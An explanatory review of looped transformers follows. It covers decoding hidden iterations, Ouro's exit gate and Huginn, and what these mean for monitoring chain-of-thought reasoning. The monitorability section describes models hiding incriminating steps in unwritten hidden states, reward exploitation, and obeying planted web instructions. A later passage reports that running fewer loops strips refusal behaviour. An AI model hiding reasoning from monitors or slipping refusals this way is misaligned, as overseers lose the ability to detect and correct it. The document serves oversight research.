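# Overseeing models that decide for themselves how long to think internally

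## Background: hidden iterations and the tools for reading them

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, is a language model that passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). Each pass is called an iteration. Some looped transformers run the same number of iterations for every token, while others have a trained component that ends the loop sooner on some tokens than on others. In both kinds, the extra iterations add no text to the output.

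This matters because people who oversee language models rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Researchers have therefore tried to decode the states between iterations, most often by converting them into words from the model's vocabulary. Because this conversion always produces some words, researchers need separate experiments to establish whether the words correspond to anything the model later uses. The results have varied with the model and the decoding method.

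### From a prompt to the next token

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all frontier language models, first converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers. This list is the token's hidden state, and it changes as the computation proceeds. The list has 5,280 entries in Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025).

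Layers then update the state one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the states of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's state separately. A layer adds its result to the existing state instead of overwriting it. With h for the hidden state and F(h) for what the layer computes from it, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

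new h = h + F(h).

The output layer follows the last layer and holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary (65,536 in Huginn). It scores each token by taking the dot product of that token's vector and the final hidden state, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software running the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

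### Running the same layers more than once

In an ordinary transformer every layer has its own parameters and runs once per token. A looped transformer reuses some or all of its layers. Its effective depth, meaning the number of layers a state passes through on the way to a token, is

effective depth = fixed layers + iterations × repeated layers.

Huginn stores only eight layers: two opening layers (the prelude), four repeated layers and two closing layers (the coda). At 32 iterations, it applies 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence. Ouro, a family of open models introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has no separate opening or closing layers and repeats its entire stack. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained both designs from scratch to compare them fairly. Each version stored 28 layers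 and unrolled to 112, as 28 × 4 in the Ouro style and 8 + 12 × 8 + 8 in the Huginn style.

Iterations add depth without lengthening the token sequence. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a design in which each iteration receives information from the previous one only through the state passed on, with no attention between them.

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) measured how repeating layers affects performance. They compared a small stack of layers used once, the same stack looped, and an ordinary model with as many separate layers as the looped model applied in total. On sums of 32 three-digit numbers, one layer used once got 0.0% right, one layer looped twelve times got 99.6%, and twelve separate layers got 100%. On synthetic school-maths problems, a single layer's accuracy rose from 24.5% with one iteration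 to 52.3% with two, 69.9% with four and 73.2% with eight, which matched an eight-layer model. The results were more mixed for language models trained on ordinary text. Twelve layers looped twice beat 24 separate layers on mathematical word problems, scoring 34.3 against 29.3, but lost on questions that require memorised facts, scoring 9.3 against 11.2. So iterations seem to help multi-step work more than recall, and multi-step work is what an overseer would most like to follow.

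Saunshi and colleagues call the intermediate states latent thoughts. They observe that a model writing out its reasoning is already a kind of loop, producing one token per round. They then prove that for any ordinary transformer that takes m steps of written reasoning, some slightly larger looped transformer reaches the same output in m iterations, given m blank tokens after the prompt. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. In their construction, each iteration fills the next blank position with the equivalent of one written token, so an observer would know where to look and how to decode what is there. Ordinary training doesn't impose this layout on a model's states.

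Looped models differ, too, in what happens to the prompt after the first iteration. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, separate carry loops from re-read loops. In a carry loop the prompt enters once, as the starting state, and afterwards exists only in the state that passes from iteration to iteration. Ouro works this way. In a re-read loop the model supplies an encoding of the prompt again at every iteration. Huginn's prelude computes this encoding, e, once; the loop then starts from random numbers, and each iteration computes

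new s = R(e, s),

where s is the state and R the repeated block. Geiping and colleagues compare the process with gradient descent, which has to consult its data at every step, and they argue that a loop given e only at the start would not be stable. *Solve the Loop* (2026) sorts the models the same way, with Ouro using the prompt's representation at the first step and Huginn and a newer model, Parcae, using it at every step.

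When Huang and colleagues added re-reading to an otherwise identical model of 730 million parameters, its score on BBH-CoT, a set of reasoning tasks with worked examples in the prompt, rose from 48.3 to 54.9. Its score on a programming test rose from 28.7 to 34.2, but its score on the MATH500 mathematics test fell from 32.8 to 29.2. They interpret the gains as a sign that later iterations keep better access to the prompt's contents.

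Someone decoding states can conclude more from a missing fact in a carry loop than in a re-read loop. The states of a carry loop must together hold everything the remaining iterations need from the prompt, so if a fact is truly missing from them, the model has lost it. In a re-read loop, the next iteration can fetch the fact again, so its absence from the current state proves very little.

### Who sets the number of iterations

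A developer can fix the iteration count in training and keep it for every input, as Saunshi and colleagues did. An operator can instead choose the count when running the model. This works with Huginn because Geiping and colleagues drew the count at random during training, with an average of 32 and an occasional much larger value, so the block learned to work at many depths. The model can also set the count itself, token by token. Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro an exit gate, a trained component that outputs the probability of stopping after each iteration. They wanted easy inputs to take few iterations and hard ones many. The operator still sets the threshold at which the accumulated probability ends the loop.

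Strictly speaking, a model decides for itself how long to compute internally only if it sets its own iteration count for each token. But much of the evidence about reading hidden iterations comes from models whose developers or operators set the count, and studies of Ouro often override the gate that would set it. Olszowiec and colleagues ran all four of their Ouro models for six iterations on every token, two more than in training, and only recorded where the gate would have stopped. The experiments in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* also force the count throughout. They test whether the block can do something useful at a given depth, not whether a controller can pick the right depth.

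There is still good reason to use such evidence. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) treats stopping as a choice of where to end a sequence of states, so a fixed iteration count and a learned gate applied to the same trained model differ only in where they stop. This does not hold during training, when the gate's probabilities also determine how heavily the errors at each iteration are weighted, so the gate can influence the states themselves.

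The table gives the dimensions that Olszowiec and colleagues list for the eight models they studied. The effective depths are calculated with the formula above, using the number of iterations in training, or the average if that number varied.

| Model | Loop | Fixed layers | Repeated layers | Iterations in training | Effective depth | Exit gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B (two versions) | carry | 0 | 24 | 4 | 96 | yes |
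| Ouro-2.6B (two versions) | carry | 0 | 48 | 4 | 192 | yes |
| LoopUS-1.7B | carry | 3 | 25 | up to 20 | up to 503 | yes |
| Parcae-1.3B | re-read | 16 | 8 | 8 on average | 80 | no |
| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 8 | 6 | 16 on average | 104 | no |
| Huginn | re-read | 4 | 4 | 32 on average | 132 | no |

All the models with exit gates here are also carry loops, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two features.

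### Why overseers read written reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out as text before its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for an automated monitor that reads this text and flags signs of misbehaviour, so that developers can block a response, replace it or examine it more closely. This method has already caught models exploiting flaws in their training rewards and obeying malicious instructions planted in web pages, because the models often write plainly that they are doing so.

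Korbak and colleagues base their main argument on the transformer's architecture. While an ordinary transformer computes a token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. It can return to the lower layers only through the written token, which the model takes as input when it computes the next one. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point, and Korbak and colleagues call this a necessity to think out loud on tasks that require such a chain. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but Korbak and colleagues consider this propensity weaker protection, because a change in training, or a model's awareness that someone is monitoring it, could remove it. Even necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, so a model could write the harmless steps and carry out the incriminating ones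 in its hidden states.

A loop opens another route from high layers to low ones, because the state that leaves the top of the repeated block re-enters at the bottom without first becoming a token. Korbak and colleagues cite Huginn's design as an architecture that might not need to verbalise any of its thoughts, and so could lose the safety advantage. How much a model can leave unverbalised in practice depends more on its effective depth than on looping itself. The looped models that Huang and colleagues trained allow no longer a hidden chain than the ordinary 112-layer model they trained for comparison. Looping does make depth easier to add, since an ordinary model needs new parameters for every additional layer, whereas the operator of a model like Huginn can run more iterations with the parameters it already has.

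The worry reached the general press in September 2026, after reports that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its Astra model. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported fears of a step towards opaque reasoning. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explained those fears in terms of the written scratchpad that models of limited depth need. The risk is to monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect what drove the model's answer or action. Monitorability is useful for more than live monitoring. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also counts audits before release and investigations after an incident as oversight tasks.

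### Turning a hidden state into words

If part of the reasoning never becomes text, an overseer has to look for it in the hidden states. The usual approach is vocabulary projection, a general name for methods that turn a hidden state into scores over the words the model can output. The simplest version, the logit lens, takes a state from the middle of the computation and applies the model's own output layer to it:

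LogitLens(h) = Norm(h) · W.

Here h is the hidden state, Norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output layer, and W is the table of vocabulary vectors. Belrose and colleagues show that the model's real scores come from h plus everything the remaining layers would add to it, and that the logit lens sets those additions to zero.

In a toy example, the state is (2, 1, 3) and the vocabulary has three words: "red" with the vector (1, 0, 0), "blue" with (0, 1, 0) and "purple" with (1, 1, 0). Without the rescaling, the dot products are 2 for red, 1 for blue and 3 for purple. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so the reading is "purple". The third number of the state has no effect, because every word vector has a zero in that place. A state of (2, 1, 300) would give the same probabilities, even if later layers used the third number for something important.

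Real models rarely lose information in quite this way, because their vocabularies are much larger than their states. Huginn's state has 5,280 numbers and its vocabulary has 65,536 word vectors, so there is generally no direction orthogonal to all of them. The full list of scores would then determine the state, apart from its overall size. But researchers look only at the top few words, so they miss anything that appears only as a slight shift across thousands of low-ranked words.

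The logit lens can also misread an intermediate state that uses a different code from the output layer's. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the assumption of a shared code as the main limitation of vocabulary projection. Suppose that in the toy model a middle layer stores the second number with its sign reversed, and a later layer flips it back. The state (2, 1, 3) then stands for (2, −1, 3). The correct scores are 2, −1 and 1, so the correct reading is "red", with a probability of about 0.71. The logit lens still returns "purple", and its output gives no sign of the mistake.

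Belrose and colleagues found problems with the logit lens in several ordinary, non-looped models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model they tried, the lens's top word was often just the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words over others. Averaged over many texts, its word probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a very small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

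Their remedy was the tuned lens, which passes the state through an added map before projecting it:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b).

Each layer has its own matrix A and offset b, and training adjusts them until the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. In the toy model, A would learn to flip the sign of the second number. The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens in every model tested and had much less bias, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) credits it with more faithful decoding, especially in early layers. However, training a map to predict the final output does not reward it for showing intermediate results that the output will not contain, and those may be what an overseer most needs to see.

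In a looped transformer, the hidden state at the end of each iteration, called the loop end, sits at the same place in the network as the state from which the model finally produces its token. Ordinary models have no such intermediate state. Olszowiec and colleagues argue that reading the loop end through the model's own output path needs no approximation. This is most convincing for Ouro, because Zhu and colleagues trained its output layer on the state after every iteration. In a model with closing layers, the reading must pass through those layers as well. This method is known as the coda lens, and *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applied it to Huginn alongside the logit lens. Olszowiec and colleagues' argument does not cover states inside the looped block. A loop-end reading also gives only the word that the model would produce if it stopped there, which can leave out much of what the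 state holds for later iterations. The Jacobian lens addresses later use more directly, through a linear estimate of how a state affects a later one, averaged over many prompts.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to detect a chosen property, such as a positive tone, rather than to produce words. It multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the property is present. In the toy example, a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) would pick up the third number, which the projection ignored. But the researcher has to know beforehand what to look for. According to course material from Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, every probe requires a predefined set of labels, and the results may not reflect how the model works on its original task. A probe may succeed because the prompt stated the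 property explicitly, or because something else in the data correlates with it.

### Three claims about a decoded state

When a projection returns a sensible word from the middle of a computation, it is tempting to conclude that the model was working with that word. The conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Decodability: a decoder can turn the state into sensible words.
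- Agreement: the words match the model's final answer.
- Use: the model's later computation depends on the decoded content.

Suppose a looped transformer is computing (3 + 4) × 5, and a projection shows "7" after the second iteration. The state is decodable but doesn't agree with the answer, 35. The model may well be using the 7, though, since the multiplication needs it, so a researcher who scored readings by agreement alone would discard the most informative one. Now suppose the projection shows "35" after the first iteration and the model goes on to answer 35. This reading is decodable and agrees with the answer. But if the researcher alters the state so that it decodes to "40", and the model still answers 35 because it has recomputed the answer from the prompt, then the model was not using the decoded content. This can easily happen in re-read loops.

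Agreement can be measured by counting matches at each iteration, but testing whether the model uses what the lens reads requires intervening on the hidden state. Belrose and colleagues proposed two conditions for the tuned lens. A direction in the hidden state that strongly affects the lens should also strongly affect the model's output, and it should affect both in the same way. For example, a change that doubles the probability of "dog" in the lens should do something similar in the model. When they removed the directions that mattered most to the lens, these tended to matter disproportionately to the model as well. This is decent evidence of use in the ordinary transformers they tested, but it does not automatically carry over to a block that a model runs many times. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models handle writing systems, applies the logit lens only to the last ten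 layers and treats the results as a sign that information can be decoded, without inferring that it plays a causal role.

A faithful readout reports the content that later computation uses and nothing that is absent. A readout can fail by omitting content, as in the toy example with the third number, or by adding content that was never in the state. Additions are a particular danger with trained decoders, which can learn to produce plausible content of their own. Belrose and colleagues chose the model's own output as their training target partly to remove the incentive to do this. An omission can let a harmful plan pass an overseer unnoticed. An addition may only raise a false alarm, but innocuous added text can hide a harmful plan as well as an omission can.

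## Ouro's exit gate: how a model chooses when to stop

A looped transformer that can stop early takes each token's output from the end of one of several loops. In Ouro, a trained exit gate selects that loop. An overseer needs to understand the gate to know which hidden state a readout should examine. The gate's selection might also be informative in itself, for instance by indicating that the token was difficult for the model. Whether it is depends on what the training rewarded and what the software does after the gate fires.

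### Learned stopping before Ouro

In 2016 Alex Graves proposed Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) for recurrent neural networks, an older type of network that processes its input step by step. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) describes ACT as an added unit that outputs a halting probability after each step. The network stops when these probabilities add up to nearly 1, and training adds a penalty for extra steps, called the ponder cost. Dehghani and colleagues brought the idea to transformers in 2018 with the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly and can vary the number of repetitions.

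An ACT network makes its prediction from a weighted mixture of the states it has passed through. PonderNet (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) makes a separate prediction from each state. Its training loss adds up the errors of these predictions, each weighted by the probability of stopping at that state. Another term in the loss pulls the stopping probabilities towards a fixed distribution that favours early steps. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) calls ACT's approach the mixture loss and PonderNet's the per-step loss.

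### Ouro's layers and outputs

Ouro follows the PonderNet pattern. It comes in two sizes, with 24 and 48 layers, and each runs its whole stack up to four times. Zhu and colleagues started with eight iterations, but the training loss spiked and the gradients oscillated, so they cut the number to four. They then built the larger model by duplicating the 24 partly trained layers of the smaller one. Training covered 7.7 trillion tokens. Further training on worked examples, mostly mathematics and code, produced a "Thinking" version of each size.

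Ouro's predictions were scored after every iteration during training, so an operator can stop the model after any iteration and still get an answer. The table shows the percentage scores that Zhu and colleagues measured when they forced every token to stop at the same iteration. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and OlympiadBench consists of competition problems in mathematics and science.

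| Model and test | 1 iteration | 2 iterations | 3 iterations | 4 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 |
| Ouro-2.6B, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 |

The second iteration brings most of the gain, and the fourth adds about one point. The argument for stopping early is that most tokens could presumably do without the last iteration.

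Looping alone doesn't make a model able to stop early. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) forced Nanbeige-4.2-3B, a looped model with two iterations and no early-exit training, to stop after the first. Its text degenerated and its scores fell to zero. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), Ouro's internal state is readable at the end of each loop because training made it so.

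### The stopping rule

The gate has the same form as a linear probe: after iteration t, it turns the hidden state into a probability, e_t. This is the probability of stopping now, given that the token has come this far. The probability of stopping at exactly iteration t is

q_t = e_t × (1 − e_1) × (1 − e_2) × … × (1 − e_(t−1)).

The last permitted iteration gets the remaining probability, so the values of q add up to 1. The loop ends at the first iteration where the running total q_1 + … + q_t reaches a threshold that the operator sets.

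As an illustration, suppose the gate outputs 0.03, 0.144 and 0.41 after the first three iterations of some token.

| Iteration | Gate output e | Probability of getting this far | Probability of stopping here, q | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 4 | not needed | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The token stops at iteration 3 with a threshold of 0.5, since 0.51 just passes, but runs to iteration 4 with a threshold of 0.52 or 0.9. The hidden states are identical in all three cases.

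The average stopping point under these probabilities is 0.03 × 1 + 0.14 × 2 + 0.34 × 3 + 0.49 × 4 = 3.29 iterations, but the rule doesn't use that average. Wu and colleagues give an example with eight possible iterations, in which the average is 3.7 but the token runs all eight at a threshold of 0.9. The last iteration holds 18% of the probability, so the running total is only 82% after the seventh.

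### What the gate learns

Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages. In the first, the gate and the language model learn together. Let ℓ_t be the prediction error at iteration t, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss for one prediction is

loss = q_1 ℓ_1 + q_2 ℓ_2 + q_3 ℓ_3 + q_4 ℓ_4 − β H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the iterations. Without the entropy term, training would push all the probability onto the last iteration. Later predictions are usually a little better, so they attract more weight. They then get a larger share of the training, improve further and attract still more. The entropy term rewards spread and so counters this. At the value of β used in the later stages of training, 0.05, an even spread over four iterations lowers the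 loss by 0.05 × ln 4, or about 0.07. Putting everything on a single iteration lowers it by nothing.

In the second stage the language model stays frozen and only the gate learns. For each token, the training procedure measures the improvement I from the previous iteration to the current one. I equals ℓ_(t−1) − ℓ_t, or zero if the error went up. The gate's target for the probability of continuing is

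target = sigmoid(50 × (I − 0.005)),

where the sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. An improvement of 0.055 gives a target of 0.92, so the gate should almost certainly continue.

Zhu and colleagues describe a target near 0 as the signal to exit, but with these constants the target can't fall below 0.44, which is sigmoid(−0.25), because the improvement is never negative. A token that has stopped improving therefore has a target of 0.44 for continuing and 0.56 for stopping. If a gate matched these targets perfectly and gave no weight to iteration 1, the running total for that token would be 0.56 after iteration 2 and 0.81 after iteration 3. At a threshold of 0.9, the token would still run all four iterations.

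The second stage raised MMLU accuracy from about 64% to 66% at an average of 2.5 iterations. But Zhu and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no training and stops when the hidden state has changed little since the previous iteration. At moderate depths, its accuracy was within one or two points of the fully trained gate's.

### Other ways to set the number of iterations

Several other designs let the number of iterations vary, and Pagadala and Mishra and colleagues place most of them beside Ouro:

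- Mixture-of-Recursions trains routers that assign each token a depth, within a compute budget fixed at training.
- AdaPonderLM has a gate at every iteration and, like ACT, a penalty on further iterations. Wu and colleagues cite its saving as about a tenth of the iterations at comparable quality.
- Think-at-Hard trains a separate component that decides, token by token, whether to iterate again.
- LoopUS turns an existing ordinary model into a looped one and adds a halting head, its version of an exit gate.
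- *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes models that loop several intermediate blocks independently. One iteration count per token no longer describes how deep such a model went.

Huginn can stop early without a trained gate. The loop ends for a token when the predicted word probabilities barely change from one iteration to the next, so an overseer knows what a stop means. The meaning of a trained gate's output depends on the details of its training.

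### Simple rules against the trained gate

The q values weight the errors in Ouro's first-stage loss, so the gate helps shape the states from which it later selects. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò tested the consequences on arithmetic modulo 23, using expressions with up to ten operations. They trained small models with four layers and up to six iterations, some with a learned gate and others with no gate and a fixed loss weight for each iteration. After training the models without a gate, they added a rule that stopped the loop once the top answer's score led the runner-up's by a set margin.

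The simple rule of fixed weights worked much better than a gate. With weights that favoured early iterations, the fixed-weight models needed an average of 1.38 iterations to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 2.80 for models with a one-layer gate and 3.58 for models with a larger, two-layer gate. The fixed-weight models reached 99% at an average of 1.55 iterations, and no gated model in that comparison reached 99% at any depth.

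To test whether the gates were choosing badly or had poor states to choose from, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted new gates to the models' states. The new gates worked well on states from the fixed-weight models, but did no better than the original gates on states from the jointly trained models. This is good evidence that the trouble came mainly from joint training.

Popescu and colleagues couldn't retrain Ouro, so they compared only stopping rules on it. They ran both model sizes on six multiple-choice tests, for twelve comparisons. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five, used fewer iterations in seven, and did both in three. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, Ouro-1.4B scored 72.8% with the gate at an average of 3.94 iterations, and 72.9% at 3.13 with a rule based on how much the hidden state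 moves. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the gate scored higher, 42.8% to 41.6%, but used more iterations. Many of the differences are small, and all come from single runs. The gate is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than rules that need no training.

Such comparisons also depend on how the researcher chooses the thresholds. Pagadala compared Ouro-1.4B's gate with a linear probe trained to predict whether the answer would change in a later iteration, with each method making one stopping decision per question. Each method's thresholds first had to keep the loss of accuracy within one percentage point on development questions. With those thresholds, the gate saved more computation than the probe on the test questions, by 2.2% of the four-iteration budget. When Pagadala also required the upper end of the loss's margin of error to stay within one point, the probe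 saved more, by 5.3% of the budget. The probe did no measurably better than an untrained rule based on how much the answer probabilities shift between iterations.

In this study, the threshold selected for the gate on OpenBookQA under the looser rule was 0.000019, yet questions still ran for about 2.4 iterations on average. On many questions, the gate's stopping probability at iteration 1 must therefore have been below two in 100,000. An overseer can use these outputs to rank questions by readiness to stop, but shouldn't read them as the probability that the model has finished.

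### Whether stopping saves any computation

Stopping early saves compute only if the software skips the remaining iterations, and Ouro's attention layers make that difficult. For each token, they store keys and values, which are lists of numbers that later tokens use to retrieve information about it. Ouro keeps a separate set for every iteration. If a token stopped at iteration 2, it would have no keys and values for iterations 3 and 4, but a later token that runs all four iterations needs them. Ouro's released code avoids this problem by running all four iterations for every token. Pagadala read the code and found that the gate only selects which iteration supplies the output, so it saves no compute.

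Mishra and colleagues fill in the missing keys and values with those from the token's last completed iteration. This worked on Ouro without retraining. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking averaged 62.3% on six tests of mathematics, science and programming while running 2.83 iterations per generated token, compared with 62.1% when running all four.

Mishra and colleagues were surprised that the fix worked so well, and traced its success to how little the stopping point varies. Nearly all tokens stopped at iteration 2 or 3, depending on the threshold, and most stopped at the same iteration as the token before. In the Thinking models with a threshold of 0.3, essentially every prompt token and about 80% of generated tokens stopped at iteration 2. They attribute this to the entropy term, which rewards an even spread for each token separately and so pushes easy and hard tokens towards the same distribution.

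Their remedy is to apply the pressure only to the average over all tokens in a training batch. They tried this on models with 160 million parameters. The number of iterations then varied widely, and the models stopped early on commas and spaces. They have not tested it at Ouro's scale. When they applied the pressure at full strength from the start of training, the model did all its computation in the first iteration, and later iterations left the state unchanged. A readout of such a model would show an answer that settled in the first iteration, however difficult the token.

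Ouro's gate has some value despite the clustering. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the gate gave higher accuracy than a fixed depth at every average number of iterations, although the gate never stopped a token at iteration 1.

Wu and colleagues found a different fault in gates trained with the mixture loss, using looped models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and up to eight iterations. During training, these models predict from a weighted mixture of all eight states. A token that stops early must predict from a single state or from a mixture of the states so far, and training never scored predictions made in either way. The gates put the average stopping point below four iterations, but at a threshold of 0.9 the tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 iterations.

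To confirm the cause, Wu and colleagues let all eight iterations run and had the model predict from the last state alone. Its error rose by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, nearly as much as the 0.24 gap between their smallest and largest models. The error did not rise for models trained with the per-step loss. Ouro's training also scores each loop end separately, so Ouro should not have this problem. But a mixture-trained model never had to predict a word from a single state during training, which is a reason to trust loop-end readings of such models less.

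Batching reduces the computation that Ouro saves by stopping early. Servers process many tokens together, and a batch usually runs until its slowest token has stopped. Wu and colleagues found that, at a threshold that preserves the quality of Ouro-2.6B, the average token skips about 10% of its iterations, while a batch of 32 tokens skips about 1%. The savings can be larger when the model handles one multiple-choice question at a time. Popescu and colleagues estimated that the gate makes Ouro-1.4B between 1.24 and 1.58 times as fast in that setting.

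### What a stopping point tells an overseer

In Ouro's released code, when a token stops at iteration 2, iterations 3 and 4 still run, and later tokens can draw on the keys and values they produce. An early stop therefore doesn't mean that the model did less hidden computation on that token. The same is true when a batch waits for its slowest token. An overseer who decoded states only up to the stopping point would miss computation that can influence the rest of the text.

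How much influence it has is harder to establish. Zhu and colleagues tried keeping only one iteration's keys and values while Ouro generated text. With only the fourth iteration's entries, the GSM8K score stayed at 78.9%, but with only the first's it fell to 18.7%. So later tokens need something that the first iteration has not produced. The success of Mishra and colleagues' fix suggests that the iterations after the stopping point add little on average, but an overseer worried about one particular token can take little reassurance from benchmark averages.

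The second-stage targets train the gate to predict whether iterating still helps, so an early stop doesn't necessarily mean the model is confident. The model may instead be stuck on a wrong answer. Suppose it gives the correct next token a probability of 10% after iteration 2 and again after iteration 3. The error hasn't fallen, so the target favours stopping, just as it would if the probability had been 99% both times. The gate may still learn to use confidence as a cue, since it has to predict the improvement from the hidden state alone.

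Olszowiec and colleagues found that the gate fires some iterations after the answer has settled, so it isn't a timely signal either. They also added random noise to the models' hidden states. In Ouro-1.4B, stronger noise raised the share of tokens with a fourth-iteration exit probability above 0.5 from 44–47% to 55–72%. In the larger model, it lowered that share, although at high noise levels both models' predictions were more certain than usual at every iteration. The mean exit probability hardly changed in either model, so the gates don't seem to track confidence consistently.

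The stopping point depends partly on the input. In the arithmetic models of Popescu and colleagues, the gates assigned a higher probability to stopping late when an expression had more operations. To test whether it matters which token gets which depth, Wu and colleagues randomly reassigned the chosen iteration counts among tokens. Their per-step model then lost about two-fifths of its advantage over a model run at a fixed depth.

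But Ouro's stopping points are too clustered to carry much of this information. If 80% of tokens stop at iteration 2 and the rest at iteration 3, a token's stopping point provides about 0.72 bits on average, less than the 1 bit from a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The gate's raw outputs at each iteration should be more informative because they don't depend on the operator's threshold. An overseer would have to calibrate them against known cases before interpreting them.

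### The depth in testing and the depth in use

The widely used model-serving program vLLM doesn't support a gate that acts token by token. When Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran Ouro with it in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, every token therefore went through the full number of iterations. Zhu and colleagues had met the same limitation when they tried to improve Ouro by reinforcement learning, which requires generating large amounts of text quickly. They first simulated early exits from full-depth runs and then trained at a fixed four iterations, but neither brought a gain.

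Newer software can use the gate to stop early. *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) describes an engine that copies a stopped token's last keys and values forward, much as Mishra and colleagues do. However, the paper's own measurements use a fixed depth of four for Ouro.

The same published weights can therefore run in at least three ways. vLLM runs all the iterations and takes the output from the last. Ouro's released code also runs all four, but takes the output from the iteration the gate selects. The newer engines can end the computation early and reuse old keys and values, which changes what later tokens attend to. A readout or monitoring result from one of these set-ups may not hold in another.

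Safety tests have the same problem. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* that looped models refuse harmful requests less reliably when they run fewer iterations, and that Ouro's gate gives harmful and harmless requests almost the same number of iterations. Wu and colleagues ask developers who report compute savings to state the stopping threshold, the batch size and how they handle missing keys and values. A safety evaluation also needs to state the threshold, how missing keys and values are handled, and any fixed iteration count. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the model in use is the one the evaluators tested.

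## Huginn: two decoders that disagree about the same state

Ouro's state at the end of each loop is easy to read because training scored a prediction after every iteration. Huginn's training scored only the prediction after the last iteration, which put less pressure on the intermediate states to be readable. Researchers have read these states mainly with the logit lens, which applies the output layer directly, and the coda lens, which applies Huginn's two closing layers before the output layer. For many of the states, the two lenses return completely different words.

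### From random numbers to a word

Huginn's loop starts from random numbers and receives the encoded prompt, e, at every iteration. A trained matrix combines the current state with e, reducing two lists of 5,280 numbers to one list of the same length. The four repeated layers, here called R1 to R4, then process the result. Geiping and colleagues started the loop from several random states and got similar trajectories, so the starting numbers seem to have little lasting effect.

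Geiping and colleagues chose the iteration count at random during training and, to save memory, adjusted the weights using only the last eight iterations of each run. One early attempt failed because the model learned to ignore the incoming state, and its predictions were as good after one iteration as after 32. The released model does use its iterations. It scored 0% on GSM8K with one iteration and 34.8% with 32, using eight worked examples and written reasoning in both cases.

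Geiping and colleagues' stopping rule ends the loop once a token's prediction barely changes. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the new probability of each word and q for its probability one iteration earlier, this is

KL = sum over all words of p × ln(p / q).

The loop ends when the divergence between successive predictions falls below 0.0005. Suppose that only two words are possible and the first has a probability of 90%. If the next iteration raises that probability to 91%, the divergence is about 0.0006 and the loop continues. If the probability rises only to 90.5%, the divergence is about 0.0001 and the loop stops.

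On MMLU questions, the rule stopped an average of 3.5 iterations later on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Early stopping barely changed the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (5.56, against 5.63 without it). To apply the rule, the software has to compute a full prediction after every iteration, which is in effect a coda-lens reading, so a stop means only that this reading has settled. The experiments described below all fixed the iteration count instead.

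### Both lenses on every layer

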